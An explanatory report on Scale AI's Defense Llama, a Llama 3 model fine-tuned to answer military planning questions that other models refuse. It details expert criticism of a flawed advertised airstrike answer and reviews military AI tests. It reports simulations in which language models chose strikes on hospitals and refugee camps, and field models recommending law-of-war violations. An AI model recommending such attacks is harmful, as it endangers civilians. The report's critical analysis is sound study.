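# Scale AI's Defense Llama and the munitions advice in its advertisement

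## What Defense Llama is and what Scale AI claimed for it

Defense Llama is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to questions and instructions. The San Francisco company Scale AI announced it on 4 November 2024 for US military and intelligence staff. Scale AI made it by further training Llama 3 on military material. Llama 3 is a model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets others download and alter. Defense Llama drew wider notice later that month, when The Intercept (2024) reported that munitions experts had found serious faults in an answer on Scale AI's website about choosing bombs.

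### Scale AI, Donovan and Llama 3

Scale AI helps other organisations train, improve and test AI. Its clients include the laboratories that develop language models, as well as businesses and governments that use them. In November 2024 The Intercept put its value at $14 billion, and Meta was already an investor (Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*). Meta has since paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake without voting rights (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*), and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI when it launched Defense Llama, is now Meta's chief AI officer. Scale AI has held Army and Air Force contracts since 2020, and its military business has kept growing. Its later deals include a Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million, which Axios first reported in *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

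Government customers access Defense Llama through Donovan, Scale AI's software platform for federal users. When the company unveiled Donovan in May 2023, it also announced the deployment of a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. This was the first deployment of its kind, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. Donovan is the software around a model, and Scale AI now advertises it as working with whichever model the customer prefers, on classified networks and networks with no outside connection.

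Defense Llama is built on Meta's Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained the Llama 3 models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and training adjusted its 405 billion internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. Pre-training teaches the model grammar and a great deal about the world, but not yet to follow instructions. In post-training, engineers teach it to follow them using examples of instructions with good responses, and then use people's preferences between responses to train it to produce the kind they prefer. Meta also added its safety training at this stage.

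Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, to change what it knows or how it answers. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, other companies can continue its training. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and added a 405-billion-parameter version in July. Scale AI did not say in its announcement which size it had used.

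### The announcements of 4 November 2024

Until that day, Meta's published terms prohibited military use of Llama. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids uses that risk death or bodily harm, and its list of examples opens with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partner companies. Several were using Llama for fairly routine work, such as Oracle, which was summarising aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin, which was writing code. Scale AI's work was closer to combat. Clegg described it as fine-tuning Llama for missions "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities".

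Meta had made an exception to its rule, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported also covered similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The prohibition still applied to everyone else, and the same wording was still in the Llama 3 policy in August 2026. Such terms have limited force once the weights are public. Meyer recounted that, days before Clegg's post, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for intelligence work without Meta's permission.

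Scale AI published its own announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), the same day. It offered the model for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities", but only inside controlled government environments on Donovan. The company's example was a planner working out how an enemy might attack a US base and how to counter the attack. Scale AI also said the model was ready to be integrated into command and control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend options while a person makes the decision. Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner, contributed a supporting statement.

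Scale AI had fine-tuned the model "over the last year", according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, so at least part of the work came before Meta's public exception. Scale AI called the product a collaboration with Meta, which suggests that Meta knew of it, but neither company explained in its announcement what terms had covered the work before the exception.

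### How Scale AI made it, and why

Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, gave the fullest account of the training to DefenseScoop on launch day. His team began with supervised fine-tuning, in which trainers supply prompts and the answers they want, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The material covered military doctrine (the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate), international humanitarian law (the law of war), and Defense Department policy on armed conflict and AI ethics.

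The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers a model towards responses people prefer. Tadross said a person reads the model's response and then supplies the kind they would have preferred. The intelligence agencies already had written style guides, so his team built many examples from those. In its announcement, Scale AI identified the standard as that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. By Tadross's account, the human feedback shaped the model's tone. He did not explain whether anyone also used it to mark answers as factually right or wrong. Scale AI described its training data as "vast" and gave no figure.

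In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (2023), Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, and Tadross described Hermes, an experimental model that Scale AI volunteers had adapted for a planning exercise at the school. The volunteers had loaded it with doctrine, publicly available intelligence and academic writing on deterrence, and students used it to study regional economies and an adversary's methods. Jensen and Tadross judged it outstanding on questions of doctrine, but added that language models tend to struggle with distances and counting. They were enthusiastic but blunt about invented answers, warning that "Falsification is still a human responsibility". Their evidence was a log of the students' questions and informal conversations with them, which cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

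Defense Llama grew partly out of work at that school and with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. Tadross's team kept running into refusals there, in which a model declines to answer because its developer has trained it to treat the subject as unsafe. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) documents that many developers state that they use human feedback to make models less likely to break their usage rules. Meta's stated targets for Llama 2, the previous generation, included terrorism and other criminal activity. Tadross thought such limits made "all the sense in the world" for the general public. But the tendency to refuse is stored in a model's weights, so commercial models still declined some questions about planning for war when approved officials ran them on classified networks. Tadross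 said that an officer who is advised to seek a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise will "slam the laptop closed".

That complaint is reasonable, since a staff officer has lawful work to do and a tool that refuses to discuss the subject does not help. But the complaint is only about whether a model will answer, and Scale AI claimed more than that for Defense Llama.

### What could check each claim

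A DefenseScoop reporter watched Defense Llama run, so the model exists, but its use is harder to confirm. Tadross said that "some users from combatant commands and other military groups" could already work with it on certain networks, but he declined to name the networks or the units. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) offers loose support. According to unnamed people with knowledge of the testing, defense agencies were trying out tools from Scale AI and several competitors, and much of the military's work with such systems appeared to consist of small projects and tests. The article does not mention Defense Llama by name.

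Later mentions of Defense Llama are scarce. Scale AI's review of 2024, *Scale Public Sector*, listed it among the company's new products. When Meta (2025) gave examples of how the US military was using Llama, it described a chat platform for special operations forces, a model that runs on laptops in the field and a project at Lockheed Martin, but not Defense Llama. By February 2026 the product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offered "custom LLMs for defense" built on Llama 3 and no longer used the old name. None of this shows that the military stopped using the model, or that it ever used it much. Classified customers do not appear in marketing, and suppliers replace models often, every few months by the estimate of Scale AI's Hisham Mohamed in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*.

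The claim that Defense Llama answers questions other models refuse is the easiest to test, because recognizing a refusal requires no military expertise. The public evidence is a live demonstration in which Defense Llama answered two questions that an unnamed commercial model would not. Scale AI ran the demonstration and picked the competitor, so it shows that a difference exists but not how large it is. Counting refusals over a few hundred questions written by outsiders would measure the difference.

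Scale AI wrote that training on doctrine, law and policy "enables the model to provide accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses". Here the company infers the quality of the answers from the training material. But a model can learn a manual's vocabulary and still get a particular fact wrong, and doctrine describes procedures more than it settles individual cases. Checking the claim requires qualified people to grade the model's answers.

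Scale AI knew how such a test might work, because the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had hired it in February 2024 to design one. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) explains the difficulty by comparing the task with testing software that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Every picture has a correct label, the "ground truth", so the tester can hold back some labelled pictures and count the software's mistakes. Written answers have no such label, since five answers to one question may all be broadly factual and yet differ in meaning because of their phrasing. The plan was for Defense Department insiders to help write questions and reference answers, with several layers of review, until each answer was as good as one would expect from a person in the military. Testers would keep this material out of training and compare language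 models against it.

Scale AI also claimed to have tested Defense Llama on benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama* reported the claim at launch, and the later product page refers to "the first Scale-created Department of Defense-specific evaluation benchmarks". It is unclear whether these came out of the Pentagon contract. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page gives a score, sample questions, a pass mark or the comparison with ordinary Llama 3 that would show what the fine-tuning had achieved. The stated purpose of the benchmarks is to ensure that the model "understands domain knowledge and government terminology", but a model could do well on terminology and still give poor advice.

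Secrecy might explain why Scale AI didn't publish the questions. It explains the missing totals less well, since the company has published results for other companies' models on national security subjects, most recently in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which describes a test on nuclear policy. Another problem is that the same company trained the model, wrote the test and reported using it on the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* considers the Pentagon's collaboration with Scale AI promising, but urges the department to go beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations" and run its own tests.

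### Answering more and answering correctly

Suppose an officer puts the same 100 questions to two models. One refuses 60 and answers 40, 36 of them correctly. The other answers all 100, 70 of them correctly. The second model gives almost twice as many correct answers, but it also gives 30 wrong ones, compared with 4 from the first. These figures are invented; Scale AI's announcement contains no comparable ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the officer can recognise one. The second model would look better in a demonstration that counted only refusals, even if most of its answers were wrong.

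Training a model on examples of answers to military questions teaches it to answer such questions, but improves its accuracy only to the extent that the examples are correct and cover the facts users will later ask about. Tadross also wanted training to give the model a professional tone, because a chatty one "doesn't instill a lot of confidence in its response". But a professional tone also makes a mistaken answer more convincing. He and Jensen had already given an example of this danger in 2023, a well-written quarterly report for the carmaker Tesla in which a language model had made up the profits.

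Scale AI's more recent work treats these qualities separately. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), the company paired each request that a model should decline with a similar, legitimate one that it should complete, because a model that refuses everything looks safe but is useless. Another test measured whether a model points out a missing fact or guesses. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, flagged the gap 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 37% of the time when it did not. This may be the most useful behaviour for a planner, since many military questions have no sound answer until someone supplies more detail about the target or the circumstances. A model trained mainly to stop refusing could easily stop asking for missing details too, and Scale AI's launch announcement does not address whether Defense Llama asked for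 them.

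## The advertised answer and what munitions experts said was wrong

Scale AI's page for Defense Llama showed a picture of an example chat about an airstrike. A hypothetical user asked for "some JDAMs" that an F-35B, a US Marine Corps fighter jet, could use "to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage". A JDAM, or Joint Direct Attack Munition, is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. Militaries give specialists the task of choosing a weapon for a given target and purpose, which is called weaponeering.

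The reply in the picture listed three guided bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. Keegan, in *Military chatbot powered by Meta AI*, reproduced one entry, which described the GBU-31(V)1 as a 2,000-pound "penetrator-guided bomb with a hardened steel penetrator" and an excellent choice for the job. GBU stands for Guided Bomb Unit. A penetrator is a bomb whose casing can break through hard material before the bomb explodes.

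The Intercept asked three weapons specialists and a legal scholar about the exchange for its article *Meta-Powered Military Chatbot Advertised Giving “Worthless” Advice on Airstrikes*, published on 24 November 2024. Trevor Ball is a former US Army explosive ordnance disposal technician, N.R. Jenzen-Jones directs Armament Research Services, and Wes Bryant is a retired Air Force targeting officer who helped plan strikes on Islamic State. Jessica Dorsey, of Utrecht University, studies the law of automated warfare. Between them they objected that the reply got facts wrong, left out things a planner has to know, and answered a question a competent adviser would have challenged. Readers can check the factual objections against public documents, but the others depend more on the experts' judgement.

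### Wrong names for real bombs

Ball told The Intercept that the warhead in the GBU-31 and GBU-32 entries "is not the (V)1" and that the United States has no 500-pound penetrator.

A JDAM's designation covers both the guidance kit and the bomb inside it, so one digit in the suffix can mean a different warhead. In a notice about a sale to the United Arab Emirates, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2015) listed both 2,000-pound versions, pairing the GBU-31V1 with the MK-84 and BLU-117 bombs and the GBU-31V3 with the BLU-109. The U.S. Navy's public fact file, *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, labels only the BLU-109 a "hard-target-penetrator". The advertised entry therefore joined the name of one bomb to the description of another. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* also gives the two versions different lengths and weights.

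Neither The Intercept nor Keegan quoted the reply's entry for the GBU-32, so it is harder to check. The Air Force lists a GBU-32(V)1/B, so the designation is genuine, and Ball's complaint must concern the warhead the reply gave it. He said the reply was trying to describe "bunker busters". The 1,000-pound bombs that take a JDAM kit are the MK 83 and BLU-110, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Israel* (2025) classes both as "General Purpose". If the reply called the GBU-32 a penetrator, as Ball's remark implies, it made the same mistake as with the larger bomb.

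Official documents also support Ball on the 500-pound penetrator. The Navy lists three 500-pound JDAM warheads and calls none of them a penetrator, and in another notice the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2025) described the most common, the MK 82, as general purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-31/32/38 JDAM* disagrees, stating that the kits fit "general-purpose or penetrating warheads in each weight class", but that sentence does not name a 500-pound penetrator. The official sheets cover only JDAM warheads, so they cannot prove Ball's wider claim about the US arsenal, but Ball appears to be right about JDAMs, which the user had asked about.

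Jenzen-Jones complained more generally of "clumsy and imprecise terminology" and said the reply confused features of different bombs. "Penetrator-guided" looks like an example, since a JDAM steers by satellite and inertial navigation, not by the penetrator it carries.

These are the reply's clearest errors and probably the easiest to fix, since software that looked up each designation in an official table would avoid most of them. The experts' other objections would still apply if the names were correct.

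### A question that needed challenging

Ball said it would be "worthless" for the chatbot to advise on destroying a building based only on the information that it was concrete. Jenzen-Jones wanted to know why the user had chosen an F-35 and a JDAM, what the building was and where it stood. Without those details, he found the reply "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user". The user had also asked to keep collateral damage low. Nobody can estimate harm to civilians without knowing who is nearby, so the reply could not have met that request even if every designation had been correct.

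The requirements in the request also conflicted. Ball pointed out that by specifying a JDAM and the destruction of the building, the user had already excluded the munitions that forces generally use to limit collateral damage. A human adviser could have noted the conflict and asked which requirement mattered more, but the reply listed three bombs instead.

Bryant thought the whole approach was naive. He said there is "no magic weapon that prevents civilian casualties" and that the munition is only one of many factors in how the US military limits collateral damage. He objected in particular to including the 2,000-pound GBU-31 in an answer about sparing civilians, because Israel had used it extensively in the first months of its Gaza campaign, killing many civilians. Bryant blamed those deaths on how Israel used the weapons.

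It's also unclear who would ask such a question. Jenzen-Jones said it would immediately show him that the person asking did not understand targeting. A weaponeer would not need to ask it. Jenzen-Jones considered it "much more dangerous" for a beginner to ask, because the reply would strengthen a probably false assumption that the weapon had to be a JDAM, and because it contained technical errors that "a nonspecialist user is less likely to question".

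Specialists might review a beginner's draft before anyone acted on it. Bryant described strike planning as the work of a team of experts "who ultimately converge on a final targeting decision", and such a team would probably catch a wrong suffix. That protection weakens if headquarters use the software to work faster with fewer staff, which is roughly what Scale AI hoped for. The company's Dan Tadross told DefenseScoop that he expected "fewer people able to access a larger swath of data" and quicker decisions. He was talking about the staff who gather information, not about weaponeers, but having fewer people handle the information still leaves fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake.

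Dorsey's objection was legal. She called the approach in the example "reductionist/simplistic and almost amateurish", and said that consulting Defense Llama in this way seemed to bypass the obligations of military planners entirely. The main obligation, set out in a paper on the law of war by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020), is to take all feasible precautions "in the choice of means and methods" when planning an attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The user in the advertisement had chosen the means before asking. A separate rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The lawful course is therefore sometimes not to attack, but a list of bombs omits that option. In her article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey argues that planners must exhaust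 their precautions before and during the assessment of proportionality.

Her comment to The Intercept goes further than the example supports. These duties bind the parties to a conflict, and a planner who reads a bad answer has not yet broken any of them. The planner can still find out who lives next to the building, choose a different weapon or call off the strike. The more plausible worry is that people will check less carefully after seeing a confident answer. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) makes that argument about military AI in general. It concludes that a useful test has to include the operators, the chain of command and the speed at which they work, as well as the model, so an advertisement can't supply that kind of evidence.

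### Scale AI's reply

Heather Horniak, a spokesperson for Scale AI, told The Intercept by email that the company had not meant the image to represent what Defense Llama can do. She said it showed only that a language model customised for defense "can respond to military-focused questions". Horniak called "ridiculous" the idea that "a hypothetical website example" represents what a user would get from a deployed model fine-tuned on relevant materials.

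Horniak had a point, because a marketing image is not a test result and none of the experts had examined the model itself. But her defence covers only the claim that Defense Llama will answer where other models refuse. Scale AI had also promised accurate answers, and it chose this example for the product's page. In her statement, as quoted by The Intercept, she did not dispute any of the errors or say what the deployed model would have answered.

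Scale AI did not reply when The Intercept asked whether Defense Department customers were using the model as the advertisement showed, and Meta declined to comment. After the inquiry, Scale AI added a small caption under the image that read "for demo purposes only". The caption is ambiguous because a demo can be a mock-up or a working product.

Scale AI no longer used the name Defense Llama on the later page, and the page's text had no question about bombs. Under the heading "Target Analysis," the company reused its launch example of an attack on a US base. It still promised accurate answers. Scale AI gave no reason on the page for the changes, so they may have been unrelated to the criticism.

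### The demonstration to DefenseScoop

The only public account of Defense Llama answering a similar question live comes from its launch-day demonstration to DefenseScoop. The Intercept later described this as "this same airstrike scenario", but while the subject was the same, the prompt differed from the one in the advertisement. The user in the demonstration was a military planner asking which munition to select against "a hardened structure" near a civilian facility while limiting collateral damage. The prompt named no aircraft and did not restrict the choice to JDAMs.

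The commercial model that Tadross ran for comparison returned an apology and a statement that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama gave a long answer that listed factors to consider, including "hardness of the target, distance from civilian facilities, environmental features, and time constraints". The first two are close to what Jenzen-Jones found missing from the advertisement. The working model may therefore have handled context better than the answer pictured on the website, which gives Horniak's reply some support.

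It is difficult to say how much support, because DefenseScoop summarised the answer and did not print it. The summary doesn't show whether the model went on to recommend a weapon or, if it did, whether it got the names right. The model mentioned that distance matters, but the article gives no sign that it asked how far away the civilians were or requested any other information. No munitions expert assessed the answer. The article's only verdict on accuracy came from Tadross himself, who said the model's answer to a different question, about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, was "very much in line with what they've actually done".

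### Who wrote the advertised answer?

Scale AI has not said publicly whether a language model or a person wrote the text in the image. Horniak's word "hypothetical" suggests a person did, but a company could also use it for real model output in an invented setting. Keegan's copy of the text omits the apostrophe in "Its an excellent choice". Language models rarely make that mistake, so it is weak evidence that a person typed the text, though Keegan could have introduced the error while copying.

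If a model wrote the advertised answer, it might have been Defense Llama, an earlier version of it or ordinary Llama 3, and only in the first case would the errors belong to the product on sale. Even then, a language model can reply differently to the same question, so one answer reveals very little about how often it goes wrong. The choice of this answer does count against the company, because marketing staff can generate as many answers as they like and publish the best. A faulty one on the website suggests that nobody who knew about munitions had looked at it, or that nobody acted on what they saw.

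If a person wrote the text, the mistakes are no evidence about the model's accuracy, but they would still suggest that the company checked the text poorly. Scale AI was selling its ability to produce good military answers, and it later stated on its product page that it tunes its defense models on "data generated from our experts". Errors in such data can end up in the model. If the people behind the advertisement had also written or reviewed the training examples, that would be a serious concern, but there is no public evidence that they did. Companies commonly leave website copy to a marketing department that doesn't work on training data.

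The advertisement is better evidence about how Scale AI reviews its own publicity than about Defense Llama. The company could have settled much of the matter by asking the deployed model the same question and publishing the answer.

The experts' criticism also has limits. According to The Intercept, all the targeting and munitions experts it spoke to found the reply flawed to the point of uselessness. Their agreement is some evidence, but The Intercept quoted only four people, including Dorsey, and they were commenting on one short text that they knew was an advertisement for a chatbot. They had no other answers to compare it with. A junior officer answering the same question in a few lines might also have written something generic, and might have mixed up the suffixes. To find out, specialists would have to grade answers from officers and models without knowing who or what wrote them. The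 criticism of the wrong designation is better supported than the rest, because the government's own documents confirm the error.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Ball called advice about a concrete building "worthless" when the adviser knows nothing else about the building. The Intercept's headline applied the word to the advertised advice as a whole. Keegan then reported that experts had called the use case "worthless", "irresponsible" and "clumsy", but each word came from a different expert and described a different thing. Bryant had called the advertising and its scenario irresponsible, and Jenzen-Jones had called the terminology clumsy. None of the three was less critical of the rest, so Keegan's summary has the tone about right, but it wrongly suggests that they gave a joint verdict on using a language model for this work.

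Inside Telecom's *Meta Facilitates Online Misinformation by Defense Llama Chatbot* was much less accurate. It credited the product's launch to Meta, presented the image as real chatbot output, and left out Scale AI's reply. It also altered quotations. Bryant had said that the model "completely fails" to suggest a suitable weapon in the example, but Inside Telecom quoted him as calling the whole tool "completely useless". It changed Dorsey's remarks to "Simplistic and dangerous", a phrase she does not use in The Intercept's report. The title is also inaccurate, since the public has no access to Defense Llama and nobody had shown it spreading anything online.

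*Sovereign Large Language Models*, an academic survey from March 2025, has an entry on Defense Llama that repeats Scale AI's account of the training material and the writing style. The entry says the model can answer defense-related questions but does not mention that experts had disputed the answer on the company's website.

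## Controlled tests of AI on military questions and plans

Researchers, companies and the US Air Force have published several tests of AI on military work since 2025, but none examined Defense Llama. The tests used other language models or, in the Air Force's case, software that it has not described in detail. The results show what similar systems get right and wrong, which helps in judging Scale AI's claims, but they cannot establish Defense Llama's error rate.

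### Military knowledge

EdgeRunner 20B is probably the closest parallel to Defense Llama with published results. Like Defense Llama, it is a freely available model trained further on military material. Its maker, EdgeRunner AI, started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the result is small enough to run on a laptop with no network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 1.6 million records. Language models wrote these by turning military documents into questions and answers, and another model corrected or discarded the poor ones.

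The company compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 on combat medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch. AI helped produce the other three sets, and three Army officers vetted them. Both models answered in their own words, and a third language model graded the answers against reference answers.

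Users can set both EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5 to reason for a shorter or longer time before answering. FitzGerald and colleagues ran each of the four test sets at low, medium and high effort, for twelve comparisons. A win here means a gap so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, on combat arms at high effort and on general knowledge at medium and high effort. GPT-5 won two, on general knowledge at low effort and on combat medicine at high effort, where EdgeRunner 20B made about 69% more errors. The other seven were ties.

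FitzGerald and colleagues call the overall result parity, but a tie means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a small test can miss a large one. EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine at medium effort, and this still counted as a tie. To show that two models are equal, the researchers would have to set in advance the largest gap they consider unimportant, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. Making twelve comparisons also makes a win by luck more likely. A standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.4%. By the published figures, both of GPT-5's wins would meet the lower threshold, but only one of EdgeRunner 20B's would.

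The company withheld the actual scores and published only relative ones. On general knowledge at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5. That would be true if GPT-5 got 5% of the questions wrong and EdgeRunner 20B about 4.7%, or if GPT-5 got 40% wrong and EdgeRunner 20B about 38%. An officer might accept a tool that gets about 5% of questions wrong, but is unlikely to accept one that gets 38% wrong.

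Outsiders cannot easily check the results either. EdgeRunner AI keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, though it offers an audit to any US service member or civil servant. It made the AI-assisted sets with an adapted version of the software that produced its training records. The company removed overlapping questions, but a shared style and similar source documents probably still favoured its model. On the cyber questions, the only set written without AI, EdgeRunner 20B did not win at any setting.

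EdgeRunner 20B still came impressively close to GPT-5 on most of the sets for a model of its size. It is unclear how much of that came from the military training, because the main results compare the model with its base model only on general tests such as school mathematics. The effect of military training on Defense Llama is also unclear, because Scale AI has not published its benchmarks.

### Choice of targets and the law of war

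A model could answer questions about the manuals accurately and still recommend an unlawful attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which actions models choose in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 is closely related to Llama 3, which Scale AI adapted.

Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets and five hit purely civilian ones, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The other five hit "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

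Drinkall's main measure is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. Llama 3.1 chose at least one such strike in about two-thirds of its simulations, compared with a third for GPT-4o and a sixth for Gemini 2.5. The averages are imprecise because each model ran only 30 simulations. The 95% confidence interval is 2.0 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 and 0.1 to 1.7 for Gemini 2.5, and only these two models differ significantly in the number of strikes. The count covers all six countries, which together could take up to 252 actions in a simulation.

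Drinkall also estimated the harm by giving each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks of that type, such as five for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values don't account for the time of day or how many people live nearby, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths.

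Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. A more basic problem for judging Defense Llama is that nobody had tuned the tested models for military work. Scale AI trained its model on the law of war, which might make it less likely to choose a hospital, but also trained it to stop refusing military requests, which might have the opposite effect. The simulations also had the model run a country, and its choices took effect, while Defense Llama advises a planner who can reject its advice. Drinkall thinks it plausible that such tendencies survive retraining, but cautions that the results do not directly predict how a model tuned for military use would behave. The results are a good reason to run the same simulations on Defense Llama.

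Two benchmarks from 2026 test legal judgement more directly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and the legal issues annotated by experts in military law. The large commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models meant for devices in the field recommended violations in nearly 70% of the cases that tested a legal limit. Compressing a model to fit cheaper hardware made its decisions much worse, but having it reason step by step before answering reduced violations. A small model's good score on doctrine questions is therefore weak evidence that its plans would be lawful.

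*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. It measured accuracy and refusals separately and reported "critical gaps".

### Matching weapons to targets

The test closest to the question in Scale AI's advertisement is DASH-2 (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), an Air Force experiment held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software to help a crew choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The crews and the software worked from a given set of targets, aircraft and weapons, whereas the advertised question included almost no information about the building.

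Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action (proposed plans for a commander to consider) in about 16 minutes, and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference at about 400 times, which is correct if one counts plans per second. The software produced 1.25 plans a second and the staff one every 320 seconds, so at that rate the software would have produced 400 in the time staff took to produce one.

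A commander waiting for a set of options would notice a smaller difference. The software took eight seconds and the staff took 960, so the software was 120 times faster. Neither figure includes the time needed to check the software's work. If an officer needed one minute to check each option, and the staff checked their own as they went, the software's ten options would take just over ten minutes, and it would be only about 1.6 times faster.

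Someone had to check the machine's plans because, the general said, they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks sound to anyone who doesn't know both the weapon and the weather. The general blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to include such factors, but he still wanted a person to make the final decision.

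*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's press release, was more positive, reporting that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". That is compatible with the general's remarks if the staff's plans failed about as often as the software's, but neither account gives an error rate for the staff. The release's only accuracy figures come from a single case, in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

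Henley also reported that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those 300 were valid, 90 would not be, and a person would have to check all 300 to find them or trust the software to rank them properly.

### Planning under time pressure

The next experiment, DASH-3, measured the accuracy of both people and machines on broader problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of the plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%.

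In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained much of the gap between the AI tools and the human planners. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents, with unclassified data instead of the real figures crews normally use. Unlike the software, people under stress forgot or misremembered some of this material.

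The company behind the winning tool had also done a lot of preparation by hand. Ohlund said it had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, someone would have to do this work before the tool could produce its quick results. He added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

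The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the typical human result. It did not publish the other tools' scores, which might be much lower than 97%. The published accounts omit the number of plans behind the percentages and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. The simulation did not fully include weather, the factor in the general's example from DASH-2, and people announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. The 97% therefore does not show that the developers had fixed that weakness.

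Even with these reservations, DASH-3 is evidence that software can beat trained people at a bounded planning task when it has clean data about the weapons and targets. It's less clear that the result has anything to do with language models, because the Air Force has not disclosed how any of the DASH tools work. Henley quotes Ohlund warning about language models untrained in military jargon, so some teams may have used them, but ordinary optimisation software could also search a table of weapons and produce thousands of combinations. The War Zone's headline called the DASH-2 errors hallucinations, the usual word for a language model's inventions, but the general's example was a factor that the developers had left out, and any kind of software can fail that way.

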